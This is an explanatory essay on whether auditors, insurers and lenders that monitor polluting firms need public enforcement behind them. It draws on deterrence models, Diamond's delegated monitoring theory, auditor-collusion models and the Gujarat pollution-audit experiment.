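# Private Monitoring and Public Enforcement: Whether Auditors, Insurers and Lenders Need a Regulator Behind Them

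## What are private monitoring and public enforcement, and when are they complements?

Private monitoring means checks on a firm's conduct by a party outside government, such as an auditor who verifies a factory's emissions report, an insurer who sends a surveyor through a chemical store before writing a policy, or a bank that has the soil tested before it lends against the land. Public enforcement means inspection, orders and penalties by a state authority. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace the economic theory of public enforcement to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long gap, to an article by Gary Becker in 1968. They also explain that private lawsuits make use of what victims know about who harmed them, but that a public authority may have to investigate when the culprit is hard to find, as with many environmental violations.

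Agencies often lack the staff to do this alone. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, notes that the Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the United States in 2006, a little over 1%. McAllister proposes that private auditors do more of the checking, under rules that the agency writes and enforces. This leaves open whether private checks work only because a regulator can penalise the violations they find, or whether they work well enough for the regulator to reduce its role.

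### Auditors, insurers and lenders

Auditors usually see more than insurers or lenders do, but have less at stake in the harm itself. McAllister describes an arrangement in which the law requires a firm to hire and pay an outside verifier. The European Union's emissions trading scheme, which covered more than 11,000 industrial sites in thirty countries when McAllister wrote, allows member states to require this kind of verification. The firm gives an accredited verifier access to all the data behind its annual emissions report. The verifier judges whether the report contains material misstatements (errors below 2 or 5 per cent, depending on the type of firm, do not count), and the firm sends that opinion to the regulator with the report. A verifier that does this badly may lose its accreditation, its reputation or its client, and the fear of losing the client gives it a reason to collude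 with the firm. The verifier can refuse to approve the report, but only the government can impose fines.

An insurer sees what the applicant discloses, what its own surveyor finds and, over the years, a record of claims. It loses money when the firm causes damage that the policy covers. It can respond through the contract by raising the premium, making a repair a condition of cover, excluding a hazard or declining to renew. But its concern ends at the policy limit, and it has little reason to worry about damage for which nobody can make the firm pay.

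A lender sees the borrower's accounts and, if land secures the loan, often an assessment of the site. It loses money if a fine, a clean-up bill or a forced closure leaves the borrower unable to repay, or if contamination ruins the value of the land. It can charge more, refuse the loan, or add an environmental covenant, a term that requires the borrower to disclose, prevent, repair or audit environmental damage. A breach may entitle the lender to demand early repayment. Banks also monitor borrowers on behalf of depositors, who could not each inspect a refinery. Economists call this delegated monitoring.

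Insurers and lenders care about harm to outsiders (an externality) mostly to the extent that the firm has to pay for it. Courts and regulators impose many of those costs.

Private monitoring differs from private enforcement, in which a private party sues. Since 1970 the US Clean Air Act has let any person sue a polluter who violates it, or sue the regulator for neglecting its duties. May (2011), in *Now More Than Ever*, calls these plaintiffs "private attorneys general". Civil penalties from these citizen suits go to the US Treasury, and a citizen generally cannot sue while the authorities are diligently prosecuting the same violation.

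An auditor gives the agency information and leaves it to decide whom to punish, whereas a citizen who sues takes over part of that decision. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, shows that such lawsuits can reduce compliance, contrary to the conventional view that private enforcement simply adds to public enforcement. Suppose an agency lets a firm with a clean record off its first violation and threatens the maximum fine for the next. Firms that have lost their clean record will then comply in order to get it back. If citizens sue the firms that the agency chose to spare, a clean record no longer protects a firm, and compliance may fall.

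So findings about lawsuits do not necessarily apply to auditors, insurers and lenders. According to *Redundant Public-Private Enforcement*, the legal literature typically treats agencies and private plaintiffs as substitutes, but the evidence is mixed even for lawsuits. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that citizen suits led to more public monitoring but fewer public sanctions.

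### The deterrence condition

The standard model treats fines as one more cost of doing business. In the basic version that Heyes sets out, a firm complies if and only if compliance costs no more than the penalty it can expect for a violation. With *c* for the cost of compliance, *p* for the probability of detection and *F* for the fine, the condition is

*c* ≤ *p* × *F*

Suppose compliance costs 100 and the regulator alone detects a violation with probability 0.1. The firm complies only if the fine is at least 1,000, since a tenth of 1,000 is 100. If a private monitor's findings reach the regulator and raise the probability of detection to 0.5, a fine of 200 is enough.

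The monitor's effect therefore depends on the fine. Below 200, the firm pollutes with or without the monitor. At a fine of 150, for instance, the monitor raises the expected penalty from 15 to 75, but the firm still saves money by polluting. Between 200 and 1,000, the firm complies only if there is a monitor. Once the fine reaches 1,000, the firm would comply anyway, so the monitor is redundant.

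Many regulators may be unable to set fines high enough to make private monitoring redundant. Becker's argument, as Polinsky and Shavell present it, is that the state should raise the fine as far as it can and inspect less, because fines merely transfer money while inspection uses up resources. But Heyes points out that fines are limited by legal maximums, by the political difficulty of severe but rarely used penalties, and by the wealth of the firm. A fine of 1,000 would make the monitor redundant, but a firm with assets of 500 cannot pay it. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it causes. The most it can expect to lose is 50 if the regulator acts alone and 250 with the monitor, which is enough to make it comply. Large companies can also create judgment-proof firms on purpose, by moving their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets.

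The monitor also has to be accurate. Polinsky and Shavell note that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence, just as missed violations do, because a firm gains less by complying if it may be punished anyway. If enforcement with the monitor also penalised one compliant firm in ten, compliance would reduce the chance of a fine by 0.4 rather than 0.5, and the fine needed to deter violations would rise from 200 to 250.

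The condition describes actual firms only roughly. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where the authorities recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. That is less than $6 per recorded violation, yet most firms comply most of the time, a puzzle economists call the Harrington paradox. The value of a clean record, described above, may explain some of it. Alm and Shimshack (2014), in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, conclude from a survey of the research that inspections and sanctions do deter violations, but that deterrence cannot explain all of the behaviour observed. It seems safer to read *F* as everything a firm stands to lose when a violation comes to light, including customers and credit as well as the penalty itself.

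### Complements and substitutes

Two activities are complements when more of one raises the effect or amount of the other, and substitutes when more of one lowers the effect of the other or the need for it. Private monitoring and public fines can be either. In the example, raising the fine from 150 to 250 turns the monitor from useless to decisive, so the two are complements over that range. Raising it from 900 to 1,100 makes the monitor useless again, so there they are substitutes.

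With many firms, the change is gradual. In this example, the detection probabilities stay the same, but compliance costs are spread evenly across firms from 0 to 200.

| Fine | Firms that comply without the monitor | Firms that comply with the monitor | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| 400 | 20% | 100% | 80 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

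The monitor contributes most at a fine of 400 and less and less at higher fines. In this example, a researcher who compared lax states with moderately strict ones would correctly conclude that monitoring and enforcement are complements, while one who compared moderately strict states with very strict ones would correctly conclude that they are substitutes. Real studies may sometimes disagree for this reason.

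Whether private monitoring and public enforcement are complements also depends on which part of public enforcement grows. Suppose the regulator alone catches 10 per cent of violations, and the regulator and monitor together catch 50 per cent. If they catch violations independently of each other, the monitor alone must catch about 44 per cent. If the regulator then inspects more and catches 50 per cent alone, the same monitor adds 22 percentage points to the probability of detection instead of 40, because more of the violations it finds are ones the regulator also finds. Monitoring thus tends to be a substitute for public *inspection* even where it is a complement to public *penalties*. In McAllister's scheme, for example, private verification may replace direct checks by the agency, while the agency keeps its sanctions. Many measures of enforcement intensity, such as actions per plant per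 year, combine inspections and sanctions, so a study that uses one of them may be averaging two opposite effects.

### Three claims that people run together

The statement that private monitoring needs public enforcement can mean at least three things:

- The quantity claim: enforcement makes private parties monitor more.
- The effectiveness claim: enforcement makes a given amount of monitoring change more behaviour.
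- The necessity claim: without enforcement, monitoring does nothing.

The quantity claim concerns the monitor's decisions. A bank has more reason to check its borrowers if a fine could bankrupt them, so the claim is plausible, but it is not guaranteed to hold. Feess (2024), in *On the interplay of public and private law enforcement with multiple victims*, models a violation that threatens several parties, where detection by any one protects them all. Each party is tempted to leave the work to the others, and the public agency might inspect *less* to get more of them to inspect, though in the model this can add only one private inspector. Where a statute requires every firm to have an annual audit, the number of audits need not depend on the fine.

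The effectiveness claim is about how the firm responds. To test it, one would hold the amount of monitoring fixed and vary the penalty. In the single-firm example, the claim holds when the fine rises from 150 to 250 but not when it rises from 900 to 1,100.

Strict regulators can lead private monitors to check more often or make each check more effective, and the two effects are easy to confuse in data. If firms with bank loans pollute less in states with strict regulators, the banks there may check more often, each check may have more effect, or the fines may reduce pollution without any help from the banks. If the improvement comes from more monitoring, a legislature could perhaps achieve it by making audits compulsory, without strengthening the regulator. If it comes from more effective monitoring, compulsory audits under a weak regulator would produce many reports but little improvement.

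The necessity claim is the strongest, and the arithmetic supports it only if the public fine is the sole penalty. If an auditor can only report to a regulator that never fines anyone, the expected fine is zero, and a firm that cares only about money will not change its behavior. But a lender can penalize the firm itself by refusing to renew a loan. If the lender detects half of all violations and refusal would cost the firm 200, the expected loss is 100, and the firm complies even without a regulator. Whether lenders would actually refuse is a separate question. Evidence for the effectiveness claim does not establish the necessity claim, since a lender might restrain polluters a little without a regulator and much more with one.

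### The US institutions behind much of the evidence

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies enforce US pollution law. EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* distinguishes administrative actions, which EPA or a state takes without going to court, from civil lawsuits and criminal prosecutions. The states and EPA resolve most violations administratively, according to the Congressional Research Service. Civil liability is strict, so a firm is liable for a violation whatever it knew or intended. EPA sets civil penalties to recover what the firm gained by not complying, and adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation. Deterrence requires this added amount. In the example above, a fine that recovered only the 100 the firm had saved would have an expected cost of 10, so a regulator acting alone would need to add 900.

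Because states do much of this work, enforcement intensity differs from state to state, and researchers can use the differences. It also changes with governments. Capital & Main's *EPA Oil and Gas Enforcement Drops in New Mexico Under Trump* (2026) counted 26 entries on oil and gas companies for 2021 in EPA's enforcement and compliance database for New Mexico, 10 for 2025 and 8 for 2026 up to 4 November. An EPA spokesman denied that enforcement had declined and said that New Mexico takes the lead on air quality within its borders. The entries include inspection reports and requests for information as well as enforcement documents, so it is unclear from the count whether inspections or sanctions fell more. In December 2025 EPA also told its staff to put quick compliance first. Formal enforcement remains available under this policy but is no longer the default response to a violation (Mondaq,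 *EPA Puts Compliance First*, 2026).

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of what industrial sites do with toxic chemicals. EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory?* traces it to the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984, and to a serious release at a similar plant in West Virginia the following year. Congress created the register in 1986. It now covers 799 chemicals and 33 chemical categories, and sites in the covered industries that handle more than a set amount must report every year how much they release to air, water and land. The programme does not limit the releases themselves, but EPA expects publicity to give companies a reason to improve. The register gives researchers yearly figures for each site. However, the sites write the reports themselves, so a fall in reported pollution could in principle reflect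 a change in reporting.

The Superfund law of 1980, the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation and Liability Act (CERCLA), sets out who pays to clean up hazardous waste. EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains that liability is strict, so care and good industry practice are no defence. Liability is also retroactive, covering acts from before 1980, and joint and several, so any one party may have to pay for the whole clean-up if nobody can separate the harm that several parties caused. The liable parties are the current owners and operators of a site, those who owned or ran it when the dumping took place, the firms whose waste it was, and the transporters who chose the site. The Congressional Research Service also describes a federal trust fund that pays for clean-up when the authorities cannot find a liable party or the party cannot pay. A company that buys a field can thus become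 liable for waste that somebody else buried there decades earlier, and the clean-up bill may leave it with less money to repay the bank that financed the purchase.

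## Why might a private monitor need a public authority behind it?

If the cost of cleaning up contaminated land ruins a borrower, the bank's depositors may lose money too. Economists can explain fairly well why depositors rely on the bank to check the land instead of each hiring a surveyor. The same explanation implies that the bank will look only for what threatens repayment, and much of the case for a public authority follows from this.

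### Why investors leave the monitoring to a bank

The theory comes from *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984). According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), earlier researchers had taken the functions of banks as given and not tried to explain why banks exist. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simpler version of the theory with numbers.

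A firm needs $1 million for a project, and 10,000 investors have $100 each. The project will be worth $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, but only the borrower sees which. If the investors asked for a share of the profits, the borrower would report no profits and keep the money. So they ask for a fixed sum and threaten to liquidate the project if the borrower pays less, which in this model destroys the project's whole value. To earn an expected return of 5 per cent, the investors have to charge 31.25 per cent interest, because one time in five the borrower cannot pay in full and they get nothing.

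An investor who could see what the project was worth would not need to destroy it. That investor could accept $1 million when there was only $1 million to be had, and insist on full payment otherwise. This would save an expected $200,000. Monitoring costs only $200 if one investor does it, but $2 million if all 10,000 do. They could appoint one person to monitor for everyone, but then they could not see whether that person had done the work. Write *K* for the cost of monitoring, *D* for the cost of giving the delegate a reason to do it properly, *S* for the saving and *m* for the number of investors. Delegation pays when

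*K* + *D* ≤ the smaller of *S* and *m* × *K*

A bank keeps *D* low because it owes its depositors a fixed sum too, and it fails if it cannot pay them. This does not help a bank with a single loan, which would fail whenever its borrower fell short. A bank with two independent loans can use the profit on one to cover the loss on the other, so it fails only when both borrowers fall short, which happens 4 per cent of the time. The banker keeps whatever remains after paying the depositors. If borrowers pay 18.875 per cent interest, the banker's share is just large enough to make $400 worth of monitoring worthwhile. That rate is much lower than 31.25 per cent, depositors still earn their 5 per cent, and nobody has to watch the bank. More loans reduce the cost of delegation further, although Diamond notes that real borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time, which limits the benefit.

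### Harm to outsiders

This model includes only the borrower, the banker and the depositors. The banker monitors to have something left after paying the depositors. If the project poisons a neighbour's well and nobody can make the firm pay for it, the loan keeps its value, so the banker would gain nothing by spending $200 to find out about the well.

Now suppose a regulator can order the firm to clean up. The project has gone well and is worth $1.4 million, and the firm owes the bank about $1.19 million. An order that costs $100,000 still leaves enough to repay the loan, so the shareholders bear all of it. An order that costs $400,000 leaves the bank about $190,000 short. A lender therefore has less reason than a shareholder to worry about ordinary fines, but it does worry about very large ones, or about borrowers so weak that even a small fine could bankrupt them. Consistent with this, the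 research summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance found that enforcement had a stronger effect on lenders' monitoring when borrowers had a higher risk of bankruptcy.

The neighbours have a problem much like that of the 10,000 investors. If pollution costs 10,000 people $100 each, a $20,000 investigation would be well worth it to them as a group, but none of them would pay for it alone. They too would benefit from a delegate. Investors can bargain because they supply the money, and in return the bank gets the right to inspect the borrower and to liquidate. People who live downwind of a factory usually have no contract with it and nothing to withhold. A public agency can act for them because a statute gives it the rights that a bank gets by contract. This is a reason to have an agency, but the agency may not do its job well, since a salaried inspector doesn't keep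 the surplus that motivates Diamond's banker to work hard.

### Debt and the minimum level of enforcement

Even when the law makes a firm pay for pollution, the firm's existing debts can stop it from cleaning up. Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* models a firm that could borrow to pay for abatement (equipment or production changes that reduce pollution) but has a debt overhang. The firm already owes so much that part of the benefit of any new investment would go to its existing creditors. Its shareholders may then refuse an investment that would be worthwhile for shareholders and creditors together.

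A made-up example, simpler than Van Tassel's model, shows how this can happen. A firm owes a bank 100. Its assets will be worth 150 or 60, with equal probability. Unless it spends 20 on abatement now, it will certainly have to pay a penalty, which the state collects before the bank collects its loan. If the assets are worth 150, the firm can repay the bank, and the shareholders bear the penalty. If they are worth 60, the firm is bankrupt with or without the penalty, the shareholders get nothing, and the penalty comes out of what the bank recovers. So the shareholders and the bank each get half of the expected benefit of abatement.

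| Penalty | Expected gain to shareholders from abatement | Expected gain to the bank | What happens if abatement costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | Nobody is willing to pay for it |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | The shareholders refuse to pay alone, but it pays them and the bank to share the cost |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | The shareholders pay for it themselves |

With a penalty of 30, the bank can lend the firm the 20 on condition that the firm spends it on abatement. The bank expects to recover 15 more on its old loan, so it needs an expected repayment of only 5 on the new one. It could ask for 10 if the firm does well and nothing if the firm fails. The shareholders would accept, because abatement saves them 30 if the firm does well. A lender without an existing loan would need an expected repayment of the full 20. It would get nothing if the firm failed, so it would have to ask for 40 if the firm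 did well, which is more than the shareholders would save.

With a penalty of 10, however, no loan contract will help. The bank and the shareholders together would have to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 10. They can agree on how to divide the cost, but neither has a reason to count the harm to people outside the contract.

This matches Van Tassel's two main results. The firm does not take the harm into account unless public enforcement reaches a minimum level, and once it does, private oversight through loan contracts complements public enforcement. The minimum also rises with the size of the pollution, perhaps because more pollution usually costs more to prevent. If abatement cost 40 in the example, the penalty would have to be at least 40 before the bank and the shareholders together had any reason to pay for it.

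The example also depends on who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. If the bank could collect before the state, it would recover 60 from the bankrupt firm with or without a penalty, so it would gain nothing from abatement. The firm would then clean up only if the penalty were at least 40, which is enough for the shareholders to choose abatement without pressure from the bank. A regulator that imposes large fines but is paid after the banks may therefore get little help from them.

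Some evidence supports the first half of the argument. *Debt overhang and carbon emissions*, which covers 2,043 firm-years in the United States from 2007 to 2020, finds that firms with debt overhang emit more carbon, partly because they invest less in abatement. But the study compares firms with different debts, not strict and lenient regulators, so it does not test whether there is a minimum level of enforcement.

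The law can also make lenders themselves liable, which would give them a reason to monitor even borrowers who could easily repay. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water (2026)* finds that firms cut investment in abatement by 14.7 per cent when a 1996 US law reduced their lenders' exposure to clean-up costs.

### How much a false report is worth

Unlike a lender, which has its own money at risk, an auditor loses nothing when a factory pollutes, and the factory may be paying the auditor's fee. Economists have studied this problem since at least 1986, when Jean Tirole modelled a principal who relies on a supervisor to report on an agent, even though the supervisor and agent can agree to hide the findings.

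Suppose a regulator fines a firm 300 whenever its auditor reports a violation. An auditor finds a firm violating a limit, but the firm could still comply at a cost of 100. The firm will pay up to 100 for a false clean report, since complying would be cheaper than paying a larger bribe. Suppose also that the regulator repeats some of the measurements (a backcheck) and catches one false report in five. For an auditor who thinks only about money to refuse a bribe of 100, the loss from being caught must be at least 500, because the auditor has a one-in-five chance of incurring it. That loss could come from fines, future fees or the value of a licence.

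If the violation has already happened, such as waste dumped in a river, the firm can only pay the fine of 300 or buy a false report. The bribe can then reach 300, and the auditor must stand to lose at least 1,500. If the legislature doubles the fine to 600 and changes nothing else, the auditor must stand to lose 3,000. Higher fines therefore make bribes more tempting to the auditor unless the penalties for auditors, or the number of backchecks, also rise.

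*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager who knows more about the firm than they do. In the model, a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe that the manager can offer, which raises the cost of preventing collusion. The shareholders therefore do not want maximum deterrence, even if the law sets no limit on punishments. This qualifies Becker's advice to raise the fine as far as possible and inspect less, at least when the inspector is open to bribes. But the paper also finds that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose, so a fine low enough to remove the temptation to bribe the auditor also makes the auditor much less useful.

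The example so far assumes that only the auditor loses money from a backcheck. If the firm also has to pay the fine when the regulator discovers a false report, such a report is worth less to it. The table compares the cases, still assuming that the regulator discovers one false report in five.

| Fine | Does the firm pay the fine if a backcheck catches the auditor? | Can the firm still comply for 100? | Largest bribe | Loss the auditor must face |
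|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | No | Yes | 100 | 500 |
| 300 | No | No | 300 | 1,500 |
| 300 | Yes | Yes | 40 | 200 |
| 300 | Yes | No | 240 | 1,200 |
| 400 | Yes | Yes | 20 | 100 |
| 400 | Yes | No | 320 | 1,600 |

In the third row, a firm that bribes the auditor still faces a one-in-five chance of a fine of 300, which costs it 60 on average, so it will pay at most 40 to avoid spending 100 on compliance. Raising the fine to 400 lowers the maximum bribe to 20. For violations that the firm can no longer undo, the same increase raises the maximum bribe from 240 to 320. Higher fines therefore make collusion less attractive for ongoing violations, provided that backchecks catch firms as well as auditors, but more attractive for past ones. So an audit is easier to keep honest if it comes while the firm can still fix the problem.

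A firm can bribe its auditor with the prospect of future business. If that business is worth 50 and the auditor fears losing it by reporting a problem, the firm has in effect offered 50 for a clean report, even if it says nothing, on top of anything else it offers.

There are several ways to protect an audit from collusion, all of them costly. Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are costly but never collude. The best arrangement may be to use internal auditors routinely and external ones at random, much as a regulator might use backchecks. Researchers have tried backchecks on pollution auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Another option is to pay auditors for refusing bribes, but Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, point out that some auditors would refuse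 anyway. A principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both. If most auditors are honest, it may be cheaper to tolerate some collusion, although this weakens deterrence.

The principal in these models need not be a government. In the 1993 model the principals are shareholders, who want an accurate report because the manager might otherwise take their money. But when the report is about pollution, shareholders may well prefer a false one, which saves them the fine. Somebody else then has to want the truth and be able to punish the auditor for hiding it. A lender or an insurer could do this if it expected to lose money from an undetected violation, but if the harm falls only on outsiders, a public authority is the obvious candidate.

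Firms can also escape fines without bribery. Heyes reviews models in which firms can hire lawyers to contest penalties, so a higher fine makes them spend more on lawyers and may even increase illegal dumping. Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by adding clean but useless parts to a plant so that an inspector is less likely to find the dirty one. More frequent inspections then encourage concealment, while more thorough ones discourage it. Heyes notes that US inspectors had to begin inspections from outside the firm's fence, whereas a contract can give a private auditor access to the whole plant. This is perhaps an argument for private auditors, but the firm also gains more from corrupting an auditor with that access.

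### Could markets do it without a regulator?

In *Signaling Social Responsibility*, Johnston (2005), a law professor, disagrees with much of this. Johnston calls it "folk wisdom" that environmental laws are only as strong as their enforcement by regulators and citizen suits, and argues that this is false. Investors, customers and buyers of companies can all penalise a polluter. If they do, the strength of the law depends less on how often a regulator acts than on how quickly they learn about a firm's liabilities.

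The argument has two parts. In the first, investors care only about money. Suppose that a factory violates the law and faces a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 1,000. A buyer who knows this will pay 100 less for the factory. The owner therefore loses 100 whether the owner keeps the factory or sells it, and up to this point the market adds nothing to the legal penalty. Johnston then gives several reasons why it may add something in practice:

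- A fine that pushes a small firm towards bankruptcy costs it more than the fine itself. If bankruptcy would destroy another 500, the expected loss is 150 rather than 100.
- Factories may pass to owners who can comply more cheaply. Johnston cites an estimate from 2001 that federal environmental rules cost small US manufacturers almost $17,000 per employee and large ones $7,000.
- A careful buyer inspects the site before the sale and may find problems that the seller did not know about.

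These are all plausible reasons to think that a given level of enforcement will achieve more than the fines alone would suggest, but they all depend on an expected legal penalty. If the chance of a fine falls to zero, the buyer has nothing to deduct from the price, the fine cannot bankrupt anybody, and the inspection before the sale has no liabilities to find. Johnston calls the effect a multiplier, and multiplying an expected penalty of zero still gives zero. This part of the argument therefore supports the view that private monitoring and public enforcement are complements at least as much as it undermines it.

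The second part could work without any environmental law. Some customers and investors care about pollution for its own sake and may pay more for the products or shares of a clean company. But customers cannot see what happens inside a factory, and dirty companies can publish the same reassuring reports as clean ones. Johnston predicts that once the public knows an industry to be harmful, every company in it will publish a social responsibility report, so the reports will not help anyone tell the companies apart. Outside auditors could certify the reports, but Johnston thinks the risk of collusion is just as great as in financial auditing, and that auditors may need to be legally liable for false reports.

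Johnston also complains that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had almost completely failed to enforce its rules on disclosing environmental risks. As a result, an honest company could not credibly promise to reveal bad news. So even the second part relies on law, but on law that punishes false statements rather than pollution. Johnston does not think the damages for false statements need to be large, because the main benefit of a lawsuit is that the plaintiff can demand internal documents from the company. If Johnston is right, a state might be able to leave more of the punishment to customers and investors, as long as it ensured they received accurate information.

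Evidence from US stock markets suggests that customers and investors do little to punish polluters. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in a company's market value after an environmental violation with the fines, damages and clean-up costs it paid. If damage to its reputation had also driven away customers or investors, its market value should have fallen by more than those costs. The asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reports a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148 of them. Share prices did fall, but by amounts similar to the legal penalties, and Karpoff and colleagues conclude that legal penalties discipline polluters more than reputation does.

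Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty on average.

These results closely resemble Johnston's starting point, in which the market passes on the legal penalty and adds nothing, but they do not refute the whole argument. The studies cover companies with traded shares, while the bankruptcy effect should matter most for small private firms, and an average can hide a few companies that lost many customers. Reputation may also work better for other kinds of harm. A customer who buys a dangerous toaster will probably not buy another from the same company, but neighbors harmed by the factory may not be its customers.

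### Do courts count as public enforcement?

The legal penalties that Karpoff and colleagues measured include damage awards as well as fines. Johnston likewise counts tort damages, which a court awards to someone the firm has harmed, among a firm's environmental liabilities. Their evidence and arguments are therefore about law in general rather than regulators in particular. Anyone asking whether private monitoring needs a public authority has to decide whether a court that awards damages counts as a public authority.

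A court that hears private lawsuits can arguably serve as the public authority behind a private monitor. Judges are state officials, and the state will eventually seize the property of a firm that ignores a judgment. A bank worried about its borrower's liabilities may not care whether the borrower would owe fines to the Treasury or damages to its neighbours. Damages can deter a firm as a fine would, with the chance of a successful lawsuit replacing the chance of detection.

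But if courts counted as public enforcement, almost all private monitoring would have public enforcement behind it, because loan covenants and insurance policies are also worth little unless a court will enforce them. The claim that private monitors need public enforcement would then be true but uninteresting. Counting courts would also obscure the choice legislators usually face, which is whether to pay for an agency with inspectors and the power to impose penalties in a country that already has courts.

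Tort liability works only if a victim knows about the harm, can prove who caused it and has enough at stake to sue. If a leak does 1,000 of damage to one farmer and a lawsuit costs 20, the farmer will probably sue. If the same leak does 5 of damage to each of 200 households, none of them will sue alone, although a joint lawsuit may solve the problem where the law allows it. An agency can act in both cases. *Environmental liability and the capital structure of firms* notes that liability deters less when a firm is judgment-proof, a weakness that public fines share.

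From here on, public enforcement includes agency orders, such as an EPA order to clean up a contaminated site, and cases where an agency or a prosecutor has to go to court to obtain a penalty. It does not include a victim's lawsuit for damages, such as a neighboring farmer's claim over a poisoned well, which is tort liability. It also does not include a bank's lawsuit over a broken covenant, which is contract enforcement.

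On this definition, an insurer that inspects a chemical store only because the neighbours might sue its client is monitoring without public enforcement. If the inspections made the store safer in a place with no active regulator, they would be a counterexample to the necessity claim. But they would not show that private monitoring can work without law, because the insurer would have no reason to inspect if the neighbours could not sue.

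## Do auditors tell the truth about the firms that pay them?

The theory of collusion predicts that a firm will get a false report whenever the report saves the firm more than lying costs the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this prediction at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the factories often reported that pollution was within the legal limit when it was not. Auditors with better incentives did this far less, and the dirtiest factories then seem to have cut their pollution.

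### The audit scheme in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996, because the Board's inspections were seen as failing, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The most polluting plants must use an engineering college or a similar institution. Plants in the next group, which the experiment covered, hire a private audit firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the Board by the following February.

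On paper, the scheme has strong protections against dishonest auditors. Each audit team needs four members with relevant degrees, and the Board recertifies it every two years. A team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board can decertify an auditor who files a false report.

The Board also has the power to close a plant that submits no audit and cut off its water and electricity, and it can close or fine a plant whose audit shows a violation. In the year before the experiment, it sent a citation (a formal legal notice) to about a quarter of the plants that later submitted audits, and it cut off water or power to about a tenth of them at least once.

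But the Board thought the audits were too inaccurate for enforcement, so it made little use of them and its review was mostly a formality. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the Board did not follow up on the reports, but lost.

Low prices suggest that many auditors did not take all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Control plants that reported paying anything paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300).

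### The experiment

The researchers worked with the Board in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Just before the 2009 audit season, they took 633 plants that appeared to need an audit and randomly assigned half to a reformed scheme. They then collected better information and removed ineligible plants from both groups by the same criteria. This left 233 plants in the treatment group and 240 in the control group, where the old scheme continued.

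The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability of a backcheck but not the dates.
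- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants. Nobody told the auditors this might happen, and the researchers did not pass the results to the Board. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups.

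The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits. In the first year, 70 per cent of treatment plants and 74 per cent of control plants submitted one, and in the second year 70 and 64 per cent did. Neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment therefore changed the quality of the audits while their number stayed roughly constant, although the auditors probably did more measuring for each report.

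### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for suspended particles from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the control group, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were between 75 and 100 per cent of this limit and only 7 per cent were above it. In the backchecks, 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were above the limit.

The backchecks did not cluster just below the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had really been cleaning up only enough to comply, in order to save money. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to exaggerate its pollution, so some of these auditors had probably just written down a figure that looked safe. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this was cheaper than sampling the air properly and documenting a very low reading.

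The table covers all the pollutants in the study. The figures follow from the paper's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

| Group | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 85% | 56% | 29 |
| Treatment | 67% | 62% | 5 |

The reform thus removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. For suspended particles, auditors in the treatment group still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the limit, while the backchecks found 14 per cent there.

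Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had hired it. The reform therefore did more than attract more honest auditors. The estimate of this difference is precise when based on the audit reports alone, but less certain after subtracting the backcheck readings, which are available for far fewer plants.

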